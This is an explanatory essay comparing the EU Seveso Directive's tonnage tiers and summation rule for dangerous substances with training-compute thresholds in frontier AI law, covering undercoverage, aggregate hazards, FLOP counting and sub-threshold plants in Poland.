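# Quantity thresholds and aggregate hazards in industrial safety and frontier AI regulation

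## What a quantity threshold counts and what it can miss

A quantity threshold imposes legal duties once a measured amount reaches a set value. Safety law uses such thresholds in many fields. The European Union's Seveso Directive sorts industrial sites into a lower and an upper tier by how many tonnes of dangerous substances they hold. Newer laws on artificial intelligence (AI) sort models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In both fields, lawmakers are concerned with harm that has not happened yet. They cannot measure that harm directly, so they use a quantity they can measure as a proxy.

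A hazard is the capacity of a substance, site or system to cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. A full chlorine tank is a hazard however well its owner maintains it, but a corroded valve raises the risk and regular inspection lowers it. Tonnage is at best a measure of hazard, because it is the same whatever the condition of the valve.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that compares a quantity of interest with a set value. Whoever exceeds the value gets more regulatory scrutiny. The report takes its examples from outside AI. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra attention from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping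 duties. Where a law sets several thresholds, the band between one and the next is a tier with its own duties. General safety law usually still applies below the lowest threshold.

Danger mostly rises gradually, but a threshold is a sharp cut-off, so some cases near it will look absurd. Wood (2009), in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria*, gives the example of pentane, a common industrial liquid that boils at 35°C in some tests and 36°C in others. At 35°C it counts as extremely flammable, and under the version of the directive then in force a site entered the lower tier with 10 tonnes of it. At 36°C it would count as highly flammable, a category in which most liquids had a threshold of 5,000 tonnes, so a difference of one degree could raise the threshold 500-fold. Wood, who worked at the European Commission's research centre, accepts that a workable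 rule will have such cut-offs.

### Why regulators count inputs

Tonnes on site and training compute measure what goes into an activity, and only indirectly what comes out. Bommasani and colleagues list four kinds of property on which a law could base an AI threshold: the developer (its number of employees, for example), the cost of the model, the model's performance on tests, and its impact once people use it. If lawmakers fear dangerous abilities, testing for those abilities seems the obvious alternative to measuring compute, and the California report recommends starting from whatever the law is meant to achieve.

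Regulators so often use quantity thresholds mainly because quantities can be estimated early. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly require a company to take care over training data if the company learns only after deployment that it is in scope. The operator of a chemical site likewise knows at the planning stage how much its tanks will hold.

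Inputs are also easier for outsiders to check. The California report warns that a law may fail when companies alone decide whether it covers them. It cites an earlier New York AI rule that led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies disclosed nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were breaking the rule or had judged themselves out of scope. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that the cloud companies that rent out processors can verify how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. Bommasani and colleagues add that this depends on somebody monitoring the processors.

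A high compute threshold also helps spare small operators, because computation costs money and the threshold therefore applies mainly to organisations that can afford the paperwork. Heim and Koessler put the processor cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using what they call an optimistic rental price and excluding staff costs. By their figures, the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually takes in smaller organisations.

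The drawback is that compute measures risk only indirectly. Heim and Koessler reason that training compute correlates with loss (the model's prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of the three correlations is tight, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes much the same view and concludes that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The AI researcher Sara Hooker goes further and doubts that the relationship between compute and risk is stable enough to base thresholds on at all. Heim and Koessler reply to her that a crude measure can still serve as an initial filter. They would use it to pick out models for closer examination, then choose safety measures based on what the examination finds.

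Chemical regulators have the same problem with a much older measure. Wood calls the thresholds for general categories of substance "highly imperfect proxies for hazard potential". V. C. Marshall, an expert the Commission consulted, defined a threshold quantity as the mass at which a substance acquires the potential for a major accident, but conceded that no single figure can express that potential. Wood found no clear explanation of how legislators chose the thresholds for toxic substances. Her best guess is that they relied on cautious expert judgement, perhaps influenced somewhat by accident history and the size of the smallest containers.

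### Undercoverage and overcoverage

A proxy can leave out something dangerous enough to regulate (undercoverage) or include something that is not (overcoverage). Wood, following the French safety researcher Hervé-Bazin, treats these as the false negatives and false positives of a screening test, and her material has many examples of both. When the EU moved chromium trioxide from "toxic" to "very toxic", for instance, some in industry complained that the change could bring under regulation numerous electroplating works that posed no major hazard. Coverage followed automatically from the classification, whether or not they were right. Only new legislation could remove the substance from coverage. The most an authority could do was let an upper-tier site include less in its required safety report.

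A compute threshold may be overinclusive if set low and underinclusive if set high, as Heim and Koessler note, and nobody knows well where the danger starts. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined this problem for small AI models. It estimated the compute needed for several campaigns of societal harm and found that existing limits on access to compute leave enough for a number of them. It also profiled ordinary business and academic work with audio, video and text models, and found that simply lowering the limits to stop the harmful campaigns would significantly disrupt that work too. If harmful and harmless uses need similar amounts of compute, no compute threshold will separate them, and regulators have to measure something else as well.

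Undercoverage has two forms. A concentrated hazard is a large potential for harm in a small counted quantity, because of potency, conditions or location. Suppose a law applies from 10 tonnes of any toxic liquid, and a small workshop keeps 200 kilograms of one that is a hundred times as poisonous per kilogram as the liquids lawmakers had in mind. The workshop holds only 2% of the threshold quantity, but its stock is as poisonous as 20 tonnes of those liquids.

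Lawmakers can correct for this if they know about the substance, though they tend to do so after a disaster. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal in India in 1984, had an upper-tier threshold of 0.15 tonnes in the directive Wood studied, against 20 tonnes for very toxic substances in general. She attributes the lower figure to the accident history.

An aggregate hazard is the combined potential for harm of several items, each of which may be below its own threshold. For example, a yard under the 10-tonne law might have four tanks holding 4 tonnes each, close enough together that a fire at one would reach the rest. Each tank is well below the threshold, but the fire would involve 16 tonnes.

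### Choosing what to add over

The obvious remedy is to add the tanks together, but the rule must define which tanks to count together, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose firm A owns two of the four tanks, firm B owns the other two, and firm A has another 4-tonne tank in a town 30 kilometres away.

| Unit the rule adds over | Largest total | Reaches 10 tonnes? |
|---|---|---|
| One vessel | 4 tonnes | No |
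| One owner's tanks at one site | 8 tonnes | No |
| Everything at one site | 16 tonnes | Yes |
| One owner's tanks at all sites | 12 tonnes | Yes, for firm A only |

Adding up all the tanks on the site captures the risk of a shared fire. Adding by owner across all sites puts firm A over the threshold partly because of a tank that could never burn with the others, and it misses firm B, whose tanks stand in the same yard. The owner's total of 12 tonnes is still useful to someone worried about a bad maintenance policy, which can spread through a company. The Seveso Directive adds over the establishment, meaning the whole location under one operator's control, which corresponds to the second row. If A and B are separate operators, the yard in this example stays below the threshold.

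AI law mostly adds over the model. To see what that includes, one needs to know what the computation consists of.

### Counting computation

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer builds the model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer runs a question through the parameters to produce an answer, without changing them.

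Both consist of very large amounts of simple arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Processor speeds are measured in FLOP per second, which differs from a total number of FLOP as speed differs from distance. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

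Such totals are hard to read unless they are written as powers of ten. The figure 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the amount by ten. So 10^26 is ten times as much computation as 10^25, even though the two figures look similar.

For the most common kind of large language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

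The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion training tokens (10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take about 32,000 A100s a week at their full theoretical speed, which real training never reaches. It is 60% of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Doubling the training text would put the model above that level with no extra parameters.

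A small model can thus have a high count. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Developers may also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each processor and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts an error of 30% with either method. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used only 5.6 × 10^24, or slightly more than 10^25.

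Errors of that size matter less than the question of which computation counts toward which model. When a developer uses another model to generate private training data, the European Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate it, including samples the developer discards. If two models are merged, the training of both counts. But in distillation, where a developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate a "parent" model, the guidelines exclude the parent's training from the new model's total. A distilled model can therefore owe much of its ability to computation counted only toward the parent, which makes it a natural candidate for a concentrated hazard.

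Heim and Koessler would use an even narrower count that includes only pre-training, the main large run. They argue that later refinement usually adds around 1% to the total, and that downstream developers repeat it so often that re-measuring would be impractical. They also report that refinement can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. This counts against excluding refinement, but they reply that tests of the finished model should detect the improvement.

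Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, a revoked American executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging voluntary code attach no duty to inference. Yet a model can achieve more by using more compute at inference, for example to reason at greater length or make many attempts at the same problem. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that compensates with extra inference compute. Those figures are best read as an illustration, since the amount of training that inference can replace must vary a good deal from task to task.

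The computation used for inference also accumulates. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model above uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a trivial amount. After 30 trillion tokens, across all its users, the model has used as much computation for inference as for training. A rule that counted this computation would raise the same problem as the tanks, because the unit could be a single request, a customer's account or the whole service. Ansari expects inference to be harder to count than training, because the requests come in huge numbers, often from other programs, and because monitoring them means looking at what people use the model for.

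## The Seveso Directive's tonnage tiers and summation rule

European chemical law has had to decide which quantities to add together since the first Seveso Directive in 1982. The directive is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1982) required the operators of certain kinds of plant to take all necessary measures against major accidents, regardless of tonnage. A heavier duty, to send the authorities details of the plant, its surroundings and its emergency plans, applied only when a listed substance reached its threshold quantity.

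The 1982 directive already counted stocks of a listed substance together if one manufacturer held them at installations less than 500 metres apart, because a short distance between installations could make an accident worse. But it applied this rule to each substance separately, so a stock of one poison was not added to a stock of another.

### From names to categories

The first directive relied mainly on a list of about 180 named substances. Wood credits such lists with clarity because anyone can look up whether a substance is covered. But keeping a list accurate takes a lot of scientific work, which the government usually pays for, and tends to cause political fights. Outsiders also may not see why one substance is listed and another is not. A new chemical as poisonous as anything on the list isn't covered by it until legislators add it.

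The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), or Seveso II, shifted the emphasis from named substances to general hazard categories. About ten categories, such as "very toxic" and "extremely flammable", determined most of the coverage, and a list of roughly 50 named substances adjusted it. When Wood wrote in 2009, Europe was the only region known to use general categories to decide which sites to cover for toxic hazards. Most other developed countries used them only for flammable substances and sometimes explosives.

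The current version is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), or Seveso III, which replaced the previous version in June 2015. It lists 21 categories and 48 named entries. If a substance belongs to a category and also has its own entry, the quantities in that entry apply.

Seveso III followed a change in how Europe classifies chemicals. Because coverage depends on classification, a site could change tier in 2015 even if the chemicals it held stayed the same. Britain implemented the directive through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). In *COMAH 2015*, Mallafrè Garcia, Fraser and Wilday (2015) expected the total number of British sites covered to change little, although more sites would move in or out of scope than the net change suggested. All three worked at the Health and Safety Laboratory, which advised the British regulator on the new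 rules.

### The two tiers

Each category or named substance normally has two qualifying quantities. A site enters the lower tier at the first and the upper tier at the second. These are some of the quantities in Seveso III:

| Substance or category | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute toxic, category H1 | 5 | 20 |
| Acute toxic, category H2 | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
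| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |
| Flammable gases in general | 10 | 50 |
| Liquefied flammable gases, including LPG | 50 | 200 |
| Petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Flammable liquids in ordinary conditions | 5,000 | 50,000 |

H1 covers the substances that are most acutely poisonous when swallowed, inhaled or absorbed through the skin. H2 covers the next most poisonous class and a third class whose members are dangerous to inhale. Chlorine belongs to H2, so its thresholds would be 50 and 200 tonnes if it didn't have its own entry. Methyl isocyanate has no lower tier, so a site with 150 kilograms of it goes straight into the upper tier. Thresholds in the annex range from one kilogram, for dioxins and related compounds, to 50,000 tonnes.

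Upper-tier operators have more duties, including writing a safety report. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority has set a different schedule based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

The European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports that the directive covered 11,059 establishments in the EU in 2022, up from 10,836 in the same 27 countries in 2018. On average, 43% were in the upper tier. Germany had 34% of the total and France 11%. Power generation and supply accounted for 15%, fuel storage for 11%, and wholesale and retail for 9%, so the directive covers many sites that most people would not picture as chemical plants.

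Most of the accidents that member states had published for 2019 to 2022 happened at upper-tier sites. This is only weak evidence that the upper tier contains the more dangerous sites. The amount of substance involved is one of the criteria that make an accident reportable, so sites with large stocks will tend to have more reportable accidents. The figures also don't include a comparison with sites below the lower tier.

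### What counts as present

The qualifying quantities apply to each establishment, and the operator must use the largest amount present, or likely to be present, at any one time. A water company's site that usually holds 8 tonnes of chlorine but has 11 tonnes after each delivery is therefore in the lower tier.

The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) covers many cases of this kind. Its answers, which came out of discussions with Commission staff, are not binding, but they show how regulators read the directive. A brief excess counts, because the directive has no exemption for short periods. In one question, the operator of a warehouse with 20 tonnes of H1 substances claimed that 16 tonnes were merely in transit. The group answered that all 20 tonnes count, because the warehouse's purpose is to store dangerous substances and that amount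 is there continuously. At an airport, kerosene counts when it is in storage tanks but not when it is in parked aircraft.

### Adding up the fractions

A site with 9 tonnes of chlorine is below the lower tier, and so is a site with 45 tonnes of an H2 liquid. If the directive tested each substance only on its own, one site could hold both and still be below it. The summation rule prevents this by converting every quantity into a fraction of its threshold. If q is the amount of a substance on site and Q is its qualifying quantity for a given tier, the tier applies when

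q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

In the procedure Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues describe, an operator first checks whether any single substance reaches its upper-tier quantity. If none does, the operator calculates the sum with upper-tier quantities. If the sum is less than 1, the operator repeats the calculation with lower-tier quantities. If that sum is also less than 1, the site is outside COMAH.

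The operator does this calculation three times. The first sum covers health hazards, meaning acute poisons and substances that can damage organs after a single exposure. The second covers physical hazards, mainly fire and explosion, and the third covers hazards to aquatic life. The Directive applies to the site if any of the three sums is 1 or more.

A substance with several kinds of hazard counts toward several sums. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues write that chlorine counts toward the health and environmental sums but not the physical one, and that its own quantities of 10 and 25 tonnes apply in both. A substance that the Directive does not name takes the quantities of its hazard categories. For example, if it is both an H2 poison and very toxic to aquatic life, the operator divides the amount present by 50 tonnes in the lower-tier health sum and by 100 tonnes in the lower-tier environmental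 sum.

Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine, 20 tonnes of an H2 liquid and 1 tonne of an H1 substance. The health sums are:

| Substance | On site (tonnes) | Fraction of lower-tier quantity | Fraction of upper-tier quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/25 = 0.24 |
| H2 liquid | 20 | 20/50 = 0.4 | 20/200 = 0.10 |
| H1 substance | 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Sum | | 1.2 | 0.39 |

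No substance reaches its own lower-tier quantity, but the lower-tier sum is 1.2, so the site is in the lower tier, though well short of the upper tier. The rule can also move a site from the lower tier to the upper. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of an H2 liquid would be in the lower tier on either substance alone. Measured against the upper-tier quantities, the two add up to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the site is in the upper tier.

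People in industry told Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues that these calculations can cause confusion. One easy mistake is to use the wrong divisor. An operator with 9 tonnes of chlorine and 5 tonnes of another H2 substance might add the two amounts because both are in H2, then divide by 50 to get 0.28. According to the Seveso Expert Group, each named substance keeps its own threshold quantity, so the correct sum is 9/10 + 5/50 = 1.0, and the site is just covered.

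Some named entries cover a group of substances. One covers a list of carcinogens, with an upper-tier quantity of 2 tonnes for all of them together. A site with 0.8 tonnes each of three listed carcinogens has a total of 2.4 tonnes, which puts it in the upper tier before the operator adds any fractions.

The fractions determine how much of one substance counts the same as a given amount of another. In the lower-tier health sum, 1 tonne of an H1 substance counts the same as 10 tonnes of an H2 substance or 2 tonnes of chlorine. In the upper-tier sum, it still counts the same as 10 tonnes of an H2 substance, but only 1.25 tonnes of chlorine. The chlorine figure changes because legislators chose chlorine's two quantities separately from those of the general categories, not because chlorine becomes more poisonous relative to H1 substances as stocks grow. The sum therefore depends on whatever judgement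 or compromise went into each quantity.

### Hazards that the rule keeps apart

Suppose a site holds 40 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and 40 tonnes of a non-flammable H2 liquid. Both have a lower-tier quantity of 50 tonnes. LPG counts as a physical hazard and the H2 liquid as a health hazard, so the physical sum and the health sum are each 40/50 = 0.8. The rule never adds the two sums, and each is below 1, so the site is outside both tiers.

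Keeping the sums separate makes some sense, because each is a rough total of one kind of harm, and a tonne of LPG does not make a toxic cloud any more toxic. But if an LPG tank explodes, it may break open a tank of poison next to it, and the separate sums leave out this kind of aggregate hazard.

If the poison is also a flammable liquid, the amount it adds to the physical sum depends on how the operator keeps it. Most flammable liquids in ordinary conditions have a lower-tier quantity of 5,000 tonnes, so 40 tonnes of one would add only 0.008. If the operator processes the liquid at a pressure or temperature that may create a major-accident hazard, the lower-tier quantity drops to 50 tonnes. The liquid then adds 0.8, which brings the physical sum to 1.6 and puts the site in the lower tier.

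Substances that react dangerously with water have their own section in the annex, and the Directive provides no sum for it. One category covers substances that react violently with water and another covers those that give off flammable gas, each with a lower-tier quantity of 100 tonnes. A single burst water main might set off both stocks at a site holding 90 tonnes of each, yet the site could stay below the lower tier unless the substances also have a health, physical or environmental classification that brings them into one of the three sums.

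### The 2% rule

Almost any large site has small amounts of many dangerous substances, for instance in laboratories and maintenance stores. The directive lets an operator leave a quantity out of the calculation if it is no more than 2% of the relevant qualifying quantity. For the lower tier, this means up to 100 kilograms of an H1 substance, 200 kilograms of chlorine or 1 tonne of LPG.

An operator can leave a very small quantity of a substance out of the count only if it is kept where it cannot initiate a major accident elsewhere on the site. The operator can leave out a rack of LPG cylinders in a far corner of the yard, but has to count the same rack if it stands against a chlorine tank. This is the only counting rule that depends on where a substance is within the site, and it addresses a problem that the separate sums leave open, that one hazard can set off another. Larger quantities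 count the same wherever they are, whether 40 tonnes of LPG are beside a tank of poison or at the other end of the site.

For a substance with more than one hazard, the Expert Group applies the 2% test to each hazard separately. For example, an operator might hold 1.5 tonnes of an unnamed substance that is both an H2 poison and very toxic to aquatic life. The 2% limit is 1 tonne for the health hazard and 2 tonnes for the environmental hazard, so if the substance's location is safe, the operator counts it only in the health sum.

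The group also allows operators to apply the rule to one location when the same substance is present in larger amounts elsewhere on the site. Taken literally, this would let a site with 60 isolated stores of 200 kilograms of chlorine each, 12 tonnes in all, count none of it. Such a site is unlikely, and if no store can affect another, it is arguably right not to treat them as one hazard. The argument is weaker if a single flood or earthquake could damage all the stores at once, a possibility the location condition does not cover. The European Commission describes accidents triggered by natural events as a growing concern.

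The exemption affects only whether and how the directive applies. The operator of an upper-tier site must still mention the small isolated quantities in the safety report and explain why they present no major-accident hazard.

### Where the quantities came from

The exchange rates in the summation rule are only as good as the thresholds behind them. In the 1980s the Commission hired two experts, Marshall and Bello, to work out thresholds systematically. Marshall combined records of past accidents with measures of severity. Bello started from physical models of a release's effects and used past accidents to check the results. According to Wood, the quantities for general categories of flammable and explosive substances come more or less from Marshall's recommendations.

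Neither method worked well for whole categories of poison. The number of people a toxic release harms depends on the concentration, the length of exposure, how the poison enters the body and how long it persists, all of which vary by substance. Bello also pointed out that models of a spreading gas cloud need details of the particular scenario, such as local weather, ground roughness and obstacles. A figure for "toxic substances" in general has to average over all these differences, which helps explain why Wood could find no clear derivation for it. She also found little further work on either method since Bello reported in 1989.

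The named entries are better documented. In 1999, Smeder reviewed them one by one for the Commission's research centre in *Substances covered by Part 1, Annex I, of the Seveso II Directive*. Accident history explains some of them. Chlorine, for example, has low threshold quantities because it is widely used and has a record of serious accidents. It was involved in 11% of the serious accidents in the Commission's database up to 1993.

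The experts overrode the classification for bromine. As a "very toxic" substance, it would have had quantities of 5 and 20 tonnes, stricter than those for chlorine, which was classified only as "toxic". The experts thought bromine was less likely to cause a major accident, so they set its quantities at 20 and 100 tonnes.

Other entries had thresholds that depended more on the number of sites covered than on the chemistry. The first directive set a threshold of 0.5 tonnes for arsenic pentoxide and related compounds. Smeder reports that Seveso II raised it to 1 tonne for the lower tier and 2 tonnes for the upper because of arguments that 0.5 tonnes would cover too many establishments. The new thresholds were still far stricter than the 50 and 200 tonnes that would have applied under the general toxic category.

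Wood gives a similar account of LPG. As an extremely flammable gas, it would have had thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes, but the Commission proposed 50 and 200 for LPG and natural gas to avoid covering too many sites. This would have put users of other liquefied gases at a competitive disadvantage, so legislators extended the higher thresholds to all liquefied flammable gases. If LPG had kept the general thresholds, the 40 tonnes in the example above would be four times the lower-tier threshold. The site stays below the lower tier partly because the sums are separate and partly because the LPG threshold was raised to limit the number of sites covered.

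Petrol has high threshold quantities for much the same reason. Under the general thresholds for its category, petrol stations across Europe would have had to meet the directive's requirements, which Wood considers economically infeasible. For ethylene oxide, she gives the reason only as "political".

The Commission consistently maintained that the threshold quantities were not precise estimates of risk, and Smeder writes that they do not necessarily correspond to the smallest amount able to cause a major accident. Holding slightly less than a threshold quantity is therefore not evidence that a major accident is impossible at a site.

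### What tonnage leaves out

Wood is concerned with properties that the law does not measure, as well as with where it draws lines on those it does, such as pentane's one-degree boundary in the previous section. Process conditions, the density of a gas or vapour, and equipment that limits exposure can all have a fundamental effect on how much escapes and how far it spreads. The general criteria also take no account of how close a site is to a town, so nine tonnes of chlorine is below the lower tier whether it is next to a housing estate or in open country.

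Smeder's report gives the opposite view on process conditions. The first directive had separate quantities for storing a substance and for processing it. Seveso II dropped the distinction, on the reasoning that the potential for a major accident "is supposed to be identical" for the same quantity wherever it occurs. This is hard to accept on engineering grounds, because a cold liquid that leaks from a tank forms a pool, while a liquid kept under pressure above its boiling point can turn to vapour as soon as it escapes.

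The legislators did make an exception for flammable liquids, which Seveso III still has. For the same liquid, the lower-tier quantity is 5,000 tonnes in ordinary conditions, 50 tonnes in hazardous process conditions and 10 tonnes above its boiling point. The Expert Group gives the example of a site that stores 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene at ordinary temperature, keeps 10 tonnes at raised temperature and pressure, and uses 5 tonnes above the boiling point. It treats these as three different substances. The sum is 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 against the lower-tier quantities and 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.25 against the upper-tier quantities, so the site is in the lower tier. If the strictest quantity applied to the whole stock, the site would be at 100 times the upper-tier threshold.

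The toxic categories have no such adjustment. Nine tonnes of chlorine in one pressurised tank count the same as nine tonnes divided among many small cylinders, although a single failure could empty the tank and would probably release little from the cylinders.

Classification can also miss a concentrated hazard, especially in mixtures. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues estimated that an ingredient for which the operator lacks toxicity data could bring a mixture into scope at a concentration as low as 0.04%, if the vapour were toxic enough. They still recommended treating the data as adequate unless they are missing for more than 1% of the mixture, because a lower cut-off would be impractical.

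### The case for general categories

Wood accepts most of these criticisms but still prefers general categories to a long list of names, mainly because the categories treat everyone alike. A substance with the relevant property is covered in every country and every industry, regardless of the industry's economic importance or influence with legislators. A clean accident record does not exempt a substance, which matters for new chemicals that have not had time to cause an accident. When scientists reclassify a substance, coverage changes automatically. Arguments about a substance mostly take place among people who classify chemicals, and concern only its hazards.

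Automatic updating also has drawbacks. After chromium trioxide was reclassified, it meant the electroplating works might fall under the directive. A list of named substances would have avoided this, but it would also have missed substances later found to be more dangerous than previously thought.

The directive corrects its categories in several ways. Named entries can raise or lower the threshold quantities for a single substance, and extra criteria can divide a category, as with flammable liquids. Legislators used both after the explosions at Enschede in 2000 and Toulouse in 2001. Military sites, the transport of dangerous goods and some other activities are exempt, mostly for practical reasons. Local experts judge case by case materials that are hard to classify, such as waste whose composition keeps changing.

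As evidence that the system works well enough, Wood notes that, apart from a few specific substances, hardly anyone had challenged the thresholds for general categories. This shows that governments and industry found the thresholds tolerable, but it is weaker evidence that the thresholds are right. Her table of problems includes only those serious enough for someone to seek a response at EU level, and she does not estimate how many dangerous sites the criteria miss. Operators of wrongly included sites have a reason to complain, but people living near a wrongly excluded site may not know it exists.

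EU law lets member states correct a threshold that is too high, but not one that is too low. They can apply stricter rules than the directive and cover more sites, so a country worried about chlorine near housing could set a lower threshold. They cannot exempt a site that the directive covers. Seveso II did allow reduced safety reports, but by 2009 authorities across the EU had approved only 12.

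## Safety reports, and chemical plants below the Seveso thresholds

A site's tier determines how much its operator must document and how closely the authorities check it. The European Union's Seveso III Directive gives every operator in scope a general duty to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. The operator must be able to prove to the authority at any time that it has done so. But the duty covers only establishments, which the directive defines as either lower-tier or upper-tier, so it does not apply to a plant below the lower tier. The general duty in the earlier 1982 directive did not depend on tonnage.

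### What each tier must produce

Operators in both tiers first notify the authority of the substances they hold, the quantity and physical form of each, and what surrounds the site. They also write a major-accident prevention policy that sets out their aims, management's responsibilities and a commitment to keep improving control of the hazards. The policy must be proportionate to those hazards, and operators must review it at least every five years.

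To carry out the policy, an upper-tier operator needs a formal safety management system that covers staff training, hazard identification, operating procedures, changes to the plant, emergencies, monitoring and audits. A lower-tier operator may use simpler arrangements based on the same principles.

An upper-tier operator must also write a safety report and an internal emergency plan for the site. Public authorities use information from the operator to write an external plan for the surrounding area. They can waive the external plan if the safety report justifies it. The European Commission reports that they most often did so because an accident would not reach beyond the site boundary. Authorities must test external plans at least every three years. By 2022 they had missed that deadline for 21% of the plans, and they mostly blamed the pandemic.

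The directive leaves it to national law whether a lower-tier operator must send its prevention policy to anyone. An upper-tier operator must convince the authority, in a safety report, that its precautions are adequate, and the authority can stop a new site from opening if the report shows serious deficiencies. Governments must also close existing sites in either tier if their precautions are seriously deficient. Between 2019 and 2022, nine member states did so at 67 sites, or 0.6% of the total.

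### How a safety report selects installations and scenarios

A refinery may have hundreds of tanks, pipes and stores, and its safety report cannot analyse them all in the same detail. The annex on safety reports has the operator narrow them down by listing the dangerous substances on the site, with the maximum quantity of each, and then identifying the installations (technical units such as reactors, tanks or warehouses) that could present a major-accident hazard.

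The operator describes the processes in the parts of the site that matter most for safety, and the ways an accident could start there. For each accident scenario, the operator gives a probability, or at least the conditions under which it would occur. The causes to consider include operating failures, floods and earthquakes, and accidents at neighbouring sites. The operator then estimates how far the harm would spread, usually with maps, and describes the equipment that would prevent or limit it. The report must also review past accidents with the same substances and processes.

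The European Union sets no tonnage threshold for choosing which installations a site's safety report should cover. For example, an upper-tier fuel depot might have a shed with 400 kilograms of chlorine for treating water. That is 4% of the lower-tier quantity, so it hardly affects the depot's tier, but the safety report should include the shed if a leak could reach a school across the road. If the same shed stood alone, the directive would not apply to it, so a small installation can get much more scrutiny inside a covered site than outside one.

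This depends on the operator recognising the hazard. If the operator dismisses an installation at the screening stage, the report will contain no scenario for it, and the authority has to notice the omission.

The thresholds do not depend on a site's location, but location matters once a site is in scope. Member states must control new building near covered sites and use their planning policies to keep appropriate distances between those sites and homes or public places. Lower-tier operators must supply information for these decisions if the authority asks. The directive provides no such protection for people who live beside a plant below the lower tier.

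### Domino effects between neighbours

In a domino effect, an accident at one site sets off or worsens an accident at another. Authorities must identify the lower-tier and upper-tier sites where this could happen because of their location, their proximity to each other and the substances they hold. The operators of those sites must then exchange enough information for each to take account of the overall hazard in its prevention policy, safety report and emergency plan, if it has them.

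This partly compensates for the directive not adding stocks across operators. Two neighbouring companies with 15 tonnes of chlorine each have 30 tonnes between them, more than the upper-tier quantity of 25 tonnes, but both stay in the lower tier and neither has to write a safety report. If the authority identifies them as a domino group, however, each has to take the other's chlorine into account in its planning.

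The authority has no duty to include a neighbouring site outside the directive's scope in a domino group. Covered operators must describe such sites in their notifications, and upper-tier operators must also consider them in their safety reports, but only as far as information is available. Operators in a domino group must cooperate in informing nearby sites that are out of scope. The directive does not require these sites to provide any information in return, so an operator may not know what is in the warehouse next door.

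The domino duty applies only if at least some sites in a group reach the lower tier. It therefore does not address the aggregate hazard from firms A and B in the first section's example, which each held 8 tonnes in the same yard, below the threshold of 10.

### What Polish plants below the thresholds hold

*Zakłady niesevesowskie* (Gajek, 2024) examines such plants in Poland. Its term "non-Seveso establishments" covers plants with less than the lower-tier quantity of a listed substance, as well as plants with large amounts of harmful substances that the directive does not count, such as many corrosive acids and alkalis.

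Poland had 479 Seveso sites at the end of 2022. The State Fire Service listed another 1,226 plants that could endanger people beyond their boundaries, and the environmental inspectorate had 760 on a similar list. The two agencies' totals differ partly because no law defines these plants or requires anyone to list them, so each agency uses its own criteria.

Ammonia was the most common substance on the fire service's list, at 531 plants, followed by inorganic acids at 480. Petroleum products were at 349 plants and LPG at 169. *Major Accident Hazard Posed by Non-Seveso Establishments in Poland* (Gajek and Michalik, 2013) breaks down an earlier version of the list by type of business. Of the 1,205 plants on that version, 450 were in the food industry, including 155 dairies and 81 meat plants, while 35 were waterworks and 12 were ice rinks. Ammonia's common use as a refrigerant probably explains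 much of this pattern. A plant can hold almost 50 tonnes of ammonia without entering the lower tier.

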